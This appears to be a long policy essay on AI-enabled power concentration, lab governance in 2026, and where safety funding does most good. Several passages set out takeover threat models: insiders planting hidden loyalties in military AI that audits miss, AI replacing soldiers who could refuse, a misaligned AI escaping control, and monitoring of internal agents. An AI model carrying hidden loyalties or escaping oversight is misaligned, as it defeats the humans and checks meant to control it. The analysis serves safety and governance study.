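The last method is exclusive access to the strongest systems. While a company keeps its best models for internal use, a few executives or officials could use them to plan a takeover, design weapons, break into computers or persuade potential opponents. At present nobody can monopolise such expertise, because skilled people work for many different employers and can quit. If OpenAI's hardware can run about 20 million AI researchers, as the estimate based on its output suggests, an executive who secretly diverted 1 per cent of them would have 200,000 skilled workers. Chan and colleagues argue more generally that checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outmanoeuvre everyone else.

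These methods work well together. Executives with exclusive access could use their best model to hide loyalties in the systems they sell to the armed forces, and those systems could then replace soldiers who might refuse to take part. But the plotters would be taking a large risk, because they would have to arm the AI and remove the people who might notice that it was misaligned. An attempted human takeover could therefore end with the AI in charge.

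Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose several countermeasures, and want them in place before AI systems are capable enough to help with a coup:

- Developers should make rules against using their systems to seize power, and enforce them on their own executives as well as on customers. Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI and oversee frontier projects more closely.
- Developers should audit models for hidden loyalties, and secure the training process well enough that insiders can't tamper with it.
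- Developers should share their strongest systems with several independent groups, and governments should buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier.

The rules matter most where AI replaces people who could have refused an order. A military system that rejected illegal commands would provide the same check as the unit that refused orders outside the Russian parliament. But whoever controls the training can remove that refusal, so the rules depend on audits to detect such changes. Audits can miss a hidden loyalty because the tester doesn't know which situation will trigger it, while the person who put it there does. Sharing access would give other groups comparable AI to defend themselves with even if audits failed, but it would also give more people dangerous capabilities.

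### Who can overrule a chief executive now

These scenarios are less worrying if somebody can stop the head of the company. How easily anyone can do so varies widely between developers.

Elon Musk is probably the hardest to remove. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, listed its shares in June 2026. *Only Elon Musk can fire Elon Musk from SpaceX, filing shows* (Wang and Binnie, 2026) reports that only holders of class B shares can remove him as chief executive and chairman. The Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Wang and Binnie that this is uncommon, since the board usually decides. Musk owned about 94 per cent of the class B shares before the listing, as Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company* reports. SpaceX also makes it hard for shareholders to sue. It bars lawsuits by holders of less than 3 per cent of its stock, a stake that would be worth $45 billion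 or more at the valuation it expected, and requires arbitration in place of class actions. Musk said in 2025 that he wanted more control over Tesla, his car company, but "not so much control that I can't be thrown out if I go crazy", which is how much he has at SpaceX.

Meta and Google also issued shares with extra votes before they went public. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes grew as early investors sold. Google DeepMind's parent company can overrule the lab's leaders. But the parent company's founders also have extra votes, so ordinary investors have little influence over who makes that decision.

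OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, so its directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control, and Microsoft held about 27 per cent after the change, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*. The company filed a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026. At the same time, its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a post arguing that a handful of companies or governments should not control AI, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). The post does not bind him. He later said that OpenAI would not list until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models, because investors might push it to put their expectations first, according to Mint's *Sam Altman Reveals Why OpenAI Is Staying Private While Anthropic Eyes IPO*.

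OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave. The employees had power because the company could not operate without them. They used it to protect Altman from the board, but another time they might refuse to follow him. A company with an AI workforce could ignore such a threat whichever side the employees took.

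Anthropic has the most elaborate arrangement. It listed on 19 November 2026, and the public can buy only one of its five classes of share. An independent body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters through a company of their own, as The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports. Each founder has one vote in that company, so any four of them can direct the whole 50.1 per cent, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, therefore needs three other founders to vote with him. One of the other founders is his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president.

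NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't dismiss Amodei directly. It can only elect and remove its own directors, who would have to act against him. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so they could in principle accept a large loss for safety. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a sound governance body with little focus on AI safety. The trust gains influence once most of the founders have left, because their special share then disappears. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board also has a safety and risk committee made up of the head of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

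The listing therefore gave Anthropic many new owners without giving them a way to overrule the company's leaders. That protects the leaders whether investors want them to hurry or to be more careful. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei promised on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic says in its prospectus that it expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve recursive self-improvement. If that goal conflicted with safety, four founders could settle most shareholder votes, and the trust would have to decide whether to use its board majority.

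All these arrangements also work only if directors have time to act. In the worked example of accelerating research, software quality rises from 32 to 512 times its starting level in about three months. A board that met once a quarter could miss the whole change between two meetings. The board would also depend on the chief executive, or on the company's AI, to tell it what was happening.

Courts are even slower. Moran (2026) reports in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers for knowingly building models that could cause catastrophic harm. Such a case may change how companies behave over several years, but it is unlikely to stop a takeover that happens within months.

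### When a government takes over

A government can overrule any of these companies, so it is both a check on them and a possible holder of the advantage. A company's freedom to refuse a government's terms is also one of the checks on the government. Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 over agreements on military use. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, sanctioned the company under two supply-chain laws, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The founders kept control of Anthropic, but a government that can punish a developer for refusing its terms can influence how the armed forces use the developer's models without owning the company.

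A government could go further and run the leading project itself. Barnett and Scher rate an American national project as high-risk for loss of control, war and a harmful order that nobody can later change. They rate its risk of misuse as low, because one central authority could apply safeguards and keep the technology from spreading. Under today's lighter regulation, they rate the risk of a harmful permanent order as medium and the risk of misuse as high. These ratings are judgements, but they illustrate a trade-off, since moving AI into fewer hands makes it harder for terrorists to get but also easier for a ruler to monopolise.

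If the United States had a single national project, it would no longer have several companies with comparable AI, each with its own reasons to resist the others. Rules inside the project could make up for some of this loss, for example by giving several agencies access. But the government could repeal those rules more easily than it could remove a strong rival company.

A faction within the government might hold the power, rather than the government as a whole. A president's staff or a security service could control the strongest systems without legislators or judges knowing about them. Chan and colleagues add that automating important state functions would reduce the number of people whose cooperation a faction needs. Election results and court rulings can restrain a government only if officials carry them out, and AI officials might obey the faction instead.

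### Matching the safety work to the holder

The table compares what the main kinds of safety work would do about each holder.

| Safety work | A misaligned AI | The heads of a company | A government or faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Helps most | Can strengthen them, by giving them AI that reliably obeys | Can strengthen it in the same way |
| Security for models and training | Makes escape harder | Stops insiders from tampering, unless the leaders can override it | Stops theft by foreign states, but not orders from the company's own government |
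| Audits for hidden loyalties | May also reveal unintended goals | Help if the auditors do not answer to the company | Help if the auditors do not answer to the faction |
| Divided access to the strongest systems | Creates more places from which an AI could escape | Gives others the means to resist | Helps if several suppliers and branches of government have access |

Alignment research could be well worth doing even though it gives more power to the people who control the AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a single winner has a 20 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, and that if it keeps control, there is a 10 per cent chance that a small group uses the AI to seize power. The total risk is 20 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 80, or 28 per cent. Halving the first risk lowers the total to 19 per cent, even though the part from human takeover rises from 8 to 9. But people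 who would not have trusted a less obedient AI to help them seize power might try it with a reliable one. If this doubled the 10 per cent chance of a seizure, the total would return to 28 per cent.

Who would hold the power depends largely on whom the AI obeys. Research that makes a model follow any instruction from its operator helps an operator who plans to seize power as much as any other. The danger from the AI, its owners and a government could all be reduced by research that makes a model follow the law, even against its operator's wishes. Developers would have to give up some control to build such a model, and outsiders would need a way to verify that they had done so.

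Strict secrecy protects a model from spies, but it leaves fewer people who know what the model can do and could warn others. It is better if a company protects its weights from outsiders and also prevents any one insider from changing the training or using the best models unobserved. Chief executives have an obvious reason to fund protection against spies but less reason to fund controls on themselves, so outside money may make more difference to those internal controls.

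### Whether brief concentration could be acceptable

An aligned AI controlled by one group could still be a catastrophe, though someone who worries mainly about extinction might regard any human control as success. A cruel ruler with perfectly obedient AI would not have to fear a mutiny or a strike, and a decisive advantage would remove the threat from foreign rivals. Even the ruler's death might not end the tyranny if the AI could carry on the same policies. Earlier tyrannies ended partly because they lacked these protections.

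Some concentrations of power may be tolerable. If several companies would otherwise rush to build systems that none of them can control, it may be safer for one accountable project to hold a temporary lead and use the time to make AI safe. Democracies already give their governments exceptional powers in wartime and take them back afterwards.

This defence requires that somebody else can remove the holder and that the power ends on a date the holder can't postpone. In the early Roman Republic, a dictator served for six months at most, and the limit held for centuries. Sulla and later Caesar took the office without that limit, and each had an army loyal to him personally. An AI workforce could give a company head or a president the same kind of support. A time limit would therefore be credible only if others controlled something the holder needed, such as the chips or a share of the strongest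 systems, until the power ended.

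## The argument for concentrating safety effort on the likely leaders

Someone who has decided which danger to reduce still has to choose where to fund the work. If a single developer will gain a decisive advantage, a short calculation can compare the candidates. It supports working with developers that could win, but it often ranks the most likely winner below a rival. People who have argued for safety work at leading companies have mostly given additional reasons, some of which would apply no matter which developer won.

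### The chance of winning times the effect of the work

Suppose that exactly one developer will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that it is developer *i*, and *c*ᵢ the chance that this developer then causes a catastrophe, whether its AI escapes control or people use an obedient AI to seize power. The total risk is the sum over all developers:

*R* = Σ *p*ᵢ × *c*ᵢ

One more unit of safety effort at developer *i*, such as ten researchers for a year, lowers *c*ᵢ by *d*ᵢ. If it changes nothing else, the total risk falls by *p*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ. The table applies this formula to two developers and a group of others, using invented numbers.

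| Developer | Chance of winning (*p*) | Risk if it wins (*c*) | Effect of one unit of effort (*d*) | Value (*p* × *d*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 10% | 1 point | 0.4 points |
| B | 0.2 | 20% | 3 points | 0.6 points |
| All others | 0.4 | 15% | | |

The total risk starts at 14 per cent. It falls to 13.6 per cent if the researchers work at A and 13.4 per cent if they work at B. A is twice as likely to win, but the researchers achieve three times as much at B, so B is the better choice. B would remain the better choice as long as they achieved more than twice as much there.

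Among a handful of serious contenders, the chance of winning, *p*, may differ by a factor of two or three, though any estimate of it is uncertain. The effect of safety work, *d*, could differ far more, since one company might put a new method into every model while another ignored it. Differences in *d* will therefore often decide the ranking among developers near the front. For a company far behind, *p* is so close to zero that no plausible *d* makes up for it. The calculation is thus a much better reason to leave out developers that cannot win than to pick the most likely winner among the rest.

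Both numbers also refer to the time when somebody wins, which may be years after the money is spent. Researchers hired today could have left by then, or a new chief executive could have closed their team. If there is an even chance that none of their work remains, *d* is half as large as it first appears.

### Copied results and faster development

Safety work at one developer can change the risk at others. Let *s*ⱼ be how far the risk at developer *j* falls because it copies the result, and *h*ᵢ the harm done if the effort speeds up developer *i*. The full value is then

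*p*ᵢ × *d*ᵢ + Σ *p*ⱼ × *s*ⱼ − *h*ᵢ

where the sum covers every developer except *i*.

Suppose the researchers at A publish a new training method, and every other developer's risk falls by half a point. The others have a combined 60 per cent chance of winning, so this adds 0.3 points to the 0.4 from A's own improvement. Suppose the researchers at B build controls that work only on B's systems. The work at A now reduces overall risk more than the work at B, by 0.7 points compared with 0.6.

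A speed-up affects the total risk in two ways. If safety work makes A's models more reliable, A can sell more of them and buy more chips. That might move two percentage points of the chance of winning to A from the developers in the table's last row, leaving B's chance unchanged. Because A's risk is 10 per cent and theirs is 15, this shift lowers the total risk by 0.1 points. But faster progress at the front also leaves everyone less time to prepare. If that raises every developer's risk by 0.3 points, the net harm is 0.2 points and the value of the work at A falls to 0.5. Safety work at B is then worth more again, provided it doesn't speed up progress.

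The order has changed twice because of effects that nobody can measure well, so a funder should not rely much on a small difference between two totals. The copying term can also be larger than the direct one. If every developer copied a result in full, *s*ⱼ would equal *d*ᵢ everywhere, and since the chances of winning add up to 1, the value before any harm would be *d*ᵢ. Who won would no longer matter, so a funder could pay for the research wherever it was done best. The case for concentrating on likely winners is strongest for work that does not spread to other developers, such as monitoring a company's own AI agents or advising its managers during a crisis.

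### What determines the effect of more effort

The effect of adding safety researchers to a company depends on how many it already has, how quickly the returns fall as more join, and how much freedom the company gives them to act. It also depends on how large the company's risk is to begin with, since researchers can't cut a 2 per cent risk by three percentage points.

A simple model that combines some of these factors assumes that a developer's risk falls by the same amount each time its safety staff doubles. The effect of one more person is then roughly *k*ᵢ/*e*ᵢ, where *e*ᵢ is the developer's current number of safety staff and *k*ᵢ measures how much the company allows a given staff to achieve. If A has 200 safety staff, B has 10, and both are equally receptive, one more person is worth 0.4*k*/200, or 0.002*k*, at A and 0.2*k*/10, or 0.02*k*, at B, which is ten times as much. The two would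 be equal if B were one-tenth as receptive as A.

In this model, a fixed number of people is best divided in proportion to *p*ᵢ × *k*ᵢ. If A and B are equally receptive, 140 of 210 people should go to A and 70 to B. Even a funder who fully accepts the single-winner case should not send everyone to the favourite, because the hundredth researcher at one company adds less than the first few at another.

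Buck Shlegeris (2025) makes a similar point about staffing in *Ten people on the inside*. He works at Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they are misaligned. He imagines a company in a great hurry that doesn't take misalignment seriously but employs ten people who do. "Ten is much better than zero", he writes, and he would like every major developer to have at least some such staff. According to a comment under the essay, the argument doesn't apply to Anthropic, because so many people there would already try to put reasonable precautions in place that one more adds much less. It might still be a good place to do research that other companies can use.

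In the model, the first few people are the most valuable. This is an important weakness, because safety work may have a threshold. Three people might be unable to monitor a company's AI agents around the clock, while thirty could do it well. Returns would then rise before they fell, and spreading staff thinly over six companies could achieve less than building one complete team. One commenter on Shlegeris's essay accepts that ten carefully chosen people could do something, but expects ten randomly selected safety researchers to accomplish little.

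How much the ten people could do also depends on their computing power. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them having 3 per cent of the company's total. Commenters thought this too generous, since ten people would be only 1 per cent of perhaps a thousand researchers. One suggested 0.3 per cent, which they said would still be enough for useful work.

### How the view developed

Bostrom supplied much of the reasoning for focusing on the leading project, though he did not conclude that safety effort should go there first. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), he considered what happens if an otherwise finished advanced AI needs six more months of work to make it safe. In a close race, a team that stopped to do this work might lose its lead, and any influence over later events, to "some other less careful developer". A safe system might also run a hundred times slower than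 an unsafe one. Only a developer with a comfortable lead could accept that slowdown, at least until somebody found a better method.

A leader under pressure will therefore adopt only methods that take little time and barely reduce performance, and if that leader wins, no other methods will have helped. This gives researchers a reason to find out what the leading projects could use, though they need not work for one of them. Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good" as long as it did not reveal too much else, and he wanted outsiders to contribute to a project's safety work and supervise its plans. He suspected that developers deceive themselves more easily about safety than about capability, because they get clearer feedback when a system performs badly than when it is unsafe.

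Funders and career advisers acted more directly. In 2017 the foundation Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. In the calculation, a board seat is an attempt to gain a large *d* with little effort, since a director can influence decisions that no researcher could. The money would also have helped OpenAI grow, so it belongs partly in the harm term.

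Anthropic's founders went further and started a frontier developer of their own. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives as a major reason for the company's existence that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems". It supports this with several claims about large models:

- The most serious problems might appear only in systems near the human level, so nobody could study them on weaker ones.
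- Some safety methods work only on large models. One example is Constitutional AI, in which a model learns to criticise and correct its own answers according to written principles.
- Researchers need to see how safety methods change as models grow, because the models that worry them most do not exist yet.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, people will need compelling evidence of it, and only experiments on large models are likely to provide that.

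On this argument, research far behind the frontier has a small *d* for every developer, no matter who will win, so safety researchers must work with the best models wherever those are. That is a good reason to give researchers access to such models, but a weaker reason to found another company to build them. Outsiders can now study open-weight models that trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to the Epoch AI estimate mentioned earlier. This was much less true in 2023. They still can't study a better model that a company keeps for its own use, which is the kind that would matter most if one developer automated its research.

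Anthropic's founders had a second reason that fits the calculation better. They wanted an organisation able to put new safety research into real systems as quickly as possible, which requires having such systems. Founding a careful company changes developers' chances of winning as well as the risk at any one developer. Suppose a new company with a 10 per cent risk takes a tenth of the total chance of winning from developers with a 15 per cent risk. The total risk falls by half a percentage point. If the extra competition makes everyone hurry, and so raises every developer's risk by half a point, the total risk returns to its original level.

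Anthropic acknowledged this danger and described a trade-off between speeding up dangerous technology and leaving the most safety-conscious researchers with systems "far behind the frontier". It said that it trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and initually used it for safety research rather than releasing it to the public. The company also has an interest in believing that it should exist, and it conceded that its work developing AI may have biased its expectations of rapid progress.

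80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers, has become more cautious about working at leading AI companies. Its June 2023 review, *Should you work at a leading AI lab?*, called such work an important option and said many of the jobs could do a lot to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but warned that some could do substantial harm. The organisation revised the review in May 2024 because events had made it more concerned, according to *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (Koehler, 2024). The recommendation there is now "it's complicated". A job at such a company may be the best choice for some readers, but other jobs could be "extremely harmful", so anyone who takes one has to be willing to leave.

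80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* tells people who already work at these companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Staff raised concerns about the company's political activities, which led to clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who led governance work there, became chief technology officer of the British government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo left to found a forecasting group and helped write the *AI 2027* report. Leung and Kokotajlo had their influence after leaving, so their careers are evidence that experience at a leading company is valuable, but they provide little evidence of how much anyone can make that company safer from within.

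Some people in the field think the whole approach was a mistake. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, an interviewer asked 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 what the movement had got wrong. One of the more common answers was that it had supported the leading companies and so fed a race between them. There was no consensus, and the sample was not meant to be representative, so the interviews show only that some informed people held this view. Adam Gleave, one of those interviewed, called it "an open question" whether one reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent an AI takeover.

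### The least careful developer

The strongest objection to working with the leaders is that effort should go to whichever serious contender is least careful. That company has the most risk to remove and usually the fewest people working on it. A careful company would hire many of the same researchers with its own money, so a donor who pays for them there may change very little. Bostrom's account of close races supports the objection, because he expects that among enough competitors, at least one team would go ahead without adequate safeguards. If any of several developers could cause a catastrophe, careful work at some of them does not stop the rest from causing it.

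In the invented example, B is the less careful company, and the objection is right about it. But the three-point effect depends on B letting the researchers do their job. If the chance of that is only 50 per cent, the expected effect is 1.5 points and the value of the work falls to 0.3, below the 0.4 for A. On the direct effect alone, B is the better choice only if it is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate. With copying and faster development included, the chance has to be above 83 per cent.

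There are good reasons to expect a careless company to refuse. The ten people in Shlegeris's essay have little political capital, so their precautions must use few resources and hardly inconvenience anyone else. If a measure slows down another team, managers will remove it. Some commenters doubt that much useful work meets this standard. One wrote that there are "approximately zero useful things" that make nobody's workflow harder, but allowed that reviewing the activity of the company's internal AI systems afterward might cause little enough trouble. Others expected managers to keep the safety staff away from the riskiest projects, stop them from publishing evidence of danger, or decide not to hire such people again. A company that had automated most of its research might need only a small trusted group, which would probably not include the ten.

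The companies that welcome safety researchers tend to be the ones where another researcher adds least. A funder who considers only willingness to accept help will therefore keep paying for work that would have happened anyway, while one who considers only carelessness may pay for researchers whom the company ignores. The best target is likely a company between these extremes, perhaps one with few safety staff whose managers are not hostile to them.

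A careless company might also become willing to adopt safety measures quickly after an accident, a leak or a threat of legislation, and it could then use people who already knew its systems. Staff who achieve nothing for two years might still be worth their salaries if this happened before the company won. That is a reason to stay in an unpleasant job, and a commenter on Shlegeris's essay usually advises against leaving companies that have very few safety staff, depending on the person's skills. But several people criticised OpenAI publicly when they left, and a public warning may achieve more than staying in a position without influence.

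There is no dispute if the leader is also the least careful contender, which Shlegeris considers quite plausible. The same company then has both the highest *p* and the most risk to remove, and safety effort focused on it can succeed only if it accepts help. He suggests that more careful companies behind it should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader can import over reducing the risks from their own systems. They have more people who care about the problem than the leader does, and they could do the most labor-intensive work, leaving the leader's few safety staff to implement the results.

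A careless leader is most likely to adopt a safety method that also improves its product. For example, a filter that catches attempts to misuse a model makes the model safer and spares the company embarrassment. The company is less likely to accept a method that only prevents a rare disaster, even for free, because the method would cause delay and bring no benefit in an ordinary year. If the leader would refuse even methods that involved no expense or delay, its *d* is zero however likely it is to win, and the money would do more good at a rival with a smaller chance of winning or in a campaign for laws that the leader would have to obey.

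## How to tell which developers are likely to get there first

A funder who multiplies the effect of safety work by a developer's chance of winning has to estimate that chance. Outsiders can infer it only from test scores, chips, money, staff and what companies disclose about automating their own research. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were at or near the top of the main test rankings. The order differed between rankings, and first place has often changed within weeks.

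### Test scores

Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, two points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI calculates that the highest score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so two points are roughly seven weeks of progress. Astra led in mathematics, but Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164 in software engineering, which is closer to AI research. Both companies have since released new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that Epoch found them nearly tied.

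Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can tune their models to particular tests, and that a model's score on its index may shift when results for other models come in. A high score also doesn't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

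The company Artificial Analysis (2026) publishes a rival measure, the Intelligence Index, which gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general ability. The lead on this index passed from Anthropic to Google and back in three weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points on 27 October. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then took first place, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 overtook it with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second with about 62 and Carbon had 60, according to Artificial Analysis's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

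Changing the tests can also change how models rank. In Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published in early September, Astra was five points behind Fable 5.1. Eight weeks later, on a revised set of tests, Astra was second and Fable 5.1 was outside the top three. The same revision widened the gap between the best closed model and the best open-weight one from 3 points to 12. Five developers each had a model that came first on at least one of the nine tests. Scores also depend on spending. Opus 5.5 scored only 35 on its lowest effort setting, which costs a tenth as much per task as its highest.

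In a third ranking, Arena, users choose between anonymous answers. In the last full week of November, Google had the top three places and OpenAI had no model in the first ten, according to IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly report on a Chinese technology site. Fable 5.2 was eighth, only 25 points behind the first model, so users would prefer the first model's answer to Fable's about 54 per cent of the time. IT之家 warns that the votes measure users' preferences, not absolute ability.

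### Chips, money and staff

Computing power determines how many experiments a developer can run now and how many AI researchers it could run once AI research is automated. The estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run about 20 million AI researchers gives an idea of the scale, but ranking OpenAI against its rivals would require similar figures for them. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found that nobody in the industry systematically reports how much computing power goes to AI-directed experiments.

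Outsiders therefore look at the largest clusters of chips and at capital spending, but both are hard to interpret. A cluster may be used mostly to answer customers' questions, and Google's capital spending also pays for its search engine and for computing used by cloud customers, some of whom are competitors. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to a million of Google's AI chips. Counting chips by owner would credit these to Google, even though they run Claude. The figures can also change quickly. In 2024 xAI said it had built a cluster of 100,000 chips in about four months.

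The cost of running a model matters too, because a developer can put more copies of a cheaper model to work on the same budget. In October Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored within four points of Opus 5.5 at about an eighth of the cost per task. Nobody outside the companies knows whether customers' prices reflect the developers' own costs, but if they do, OpenAI could run about eight times as many copies of a slightly weaker model for the same money.

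A company's revenue shows how much of its growth it can fund itself, and its valuation shows how much more it could raise from investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI had postponed its stock market listing to 2027 and was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion when it listed two days after that report. However, investors value expected profits, and a company that withheld its best model to speed up its own research would lose sales just as its chance of winning rose. AI revenue is an especially poor guide to Google and Meta, which can buy chips with their advertising income.

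Staff numbers are the least useful way to tell the contenders apart, because researchers often move between companies. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026 with a public warning about self-improving AI, had previously worked at OpenAI. Meta recruited researchers from its rivals in 2025 with very large pay packages, and by November 2026 its model Muse Wonder was level with third place on Arena. Other factors may have contributed, but this suggests that a rich company can rebuild a weak team within about 18 months. Staff numbers would matter even less once AI did most of the research.

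### Automation of the developer's own research

The most direct indicator is how far a developer has automated its own research, because that automation would produce an intelligence explosion. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent is a self-assessment. An outside estimate, made by METR in November and reported by Mowshowitz in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, is that AI speeds up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and perhaps as much as 3. A rival that started from the same pace but sped up by a factor of only 1.4 would make about a quarter less progress each month than Anthropic at 1.9. Without similar estimates for other developers, nobody can say whether any of them is that far behind.

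For the other developers, the evidence is mostly plans and milestones, which the Associated Press collected in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, published in the Los Angeles Times. OpenAI said in September that it had built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. It wants an automated researcher by March 2028. Elon Musk said in March that xAI might fully automate the improvement of its models by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027, but his forecasts for self-driving cars were repeatedly years too early. Microsoft says it wants AI with limited autonomy.

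In November OpenAI also classified GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for self-improvement under its own safety rules, the first model it had released to the public at that level. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, the version of Fable 5.2 with looser safeguards, did not cross a comparable threshold for autonomy. Mowshowitz thinks METR's estimate contradicts that decision. The two companies may therefore differ more in how they apply their rules than in what their models can do. Sarma and colleagues write that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors, so no developer is publicly known to have completed the self-improvement loop.

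### The contenders in late 2026

The table shows the position at the end of November 2026, but the scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash are from October, as are the individual tests that Kimi and Muse Wonder led.

| Developer | Leading public model and its standing | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2: first on the Intelligence Index (65), level with OpenAI on Epoch's index | The best-documented automation of its own research | Depends partly on a competitor's chips |
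| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra: second on the Intelligence Index (about 62) | Leads on some scientific tests, and has a dated plan for an automated researcher | Scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra and briefly paused training to improve safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon: 60 on the Intelligence Index, first on Arena | Its parent company designs its own chips and has a large advertising income | Behind both rivals on Epoch's index |
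| Meta | Muse Wonder: level with third place on Arena | Advertising income | Led only one of the nine Intelligence Index tests in October |
| xAI | Grok 4.7: 29th on Arena's ranking for web design | Builds data centres quickly, with SpaceX's money behind it | Far behind on that ranking |
| Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek (China) | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 in October and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 32; Alibaba's Qwen4 Max is ninth for web design | Kimi led one of the nine tests | Less computing power in China |
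| Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop | None in Arena's top ten | Focus on self-improvement | No established products to pay for chips |

Epoch AI finds that every model to reach the top of its index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have been an average of seven months behind. A Chinese developer could still get there first if its government gave it most of the country's chips, or if it stole a leading developer's model.

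The start-ups are harder to assess. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, describes Recursive as wholly committed to self-improvement and names the other three as working on the same idea. He tried a small version by asking a commercial AI system to train a language model from scratch. The system did so without further instructions and then tested improvements, but the resulting model was poor because the system had so little computing power. Carrying out the steps is evidently no longer the scarce skill, which is bad for a start-up with clever methods and few chips. A start-up's best hope is an algorithm that makes far better use of few chips, and it would have to keep that algorithm secret from larger companies.

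### Whom an observer would have picked

Past predictions would be the best test of whether anyone can identify the winner early. Forecasters left few systematic ones, so the picks below are reconstructions, and hindsight makes them look easier than they were. The picks can be compared only with which developers led later, because nobody has gained a decisive advantage yet.

In 2016 most observers would have picked DeepMind as the developer most likely to get there first. Its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol that March, when OpenAI was a few months old and Anthropic and xAI did not exist. DeepMind has remained a serious contender, but a funder who had placed every safety researcher there would have had none at OpenAI when it built GPT-3 and GPT-4, the most important language models between 2016 and 2023.

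The choice was harder in 2020. OpenAI released GPT-3 in June, and in November DeepMind's AlphaFold solved much of the problem of predicting how proteins fold. Someone who chose OpenAI would have done well, since it led the field three years later. But in 2021 several of the people behind GPT-3 left to found Anthropic, taking part of OpenAI's advantage to a company that nobody could have chosen in 2020. Anthropic now has the highest score on the Intelligence Index.

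In 2023 OpenAI was the easy choice, because GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year. No model has led for nearly as long since, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. From February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026, first place changed 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that rate, first place would change about 15 more times within two years.

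These changes make the leading developer look less predictable than it was, because they are changes in the leading model, and a company often overtakes its own model. OpenAI built four of the first five reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering) that set records on Epoch AI's index from September 2024. The exception, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, led for 16 days. A funder who picked OpenAI throughout would have been right much more often than one who had to name the leading model. Some changes may also be measurement error, because the confidence intervals of successive record-holders overlap.

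A short list would have done even better. A 2023 list of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic would have included all three companies behind the top models of November 2026. A list from 2016 would have missed Anthropic, which was founded in 2021.

### What public rankings miss

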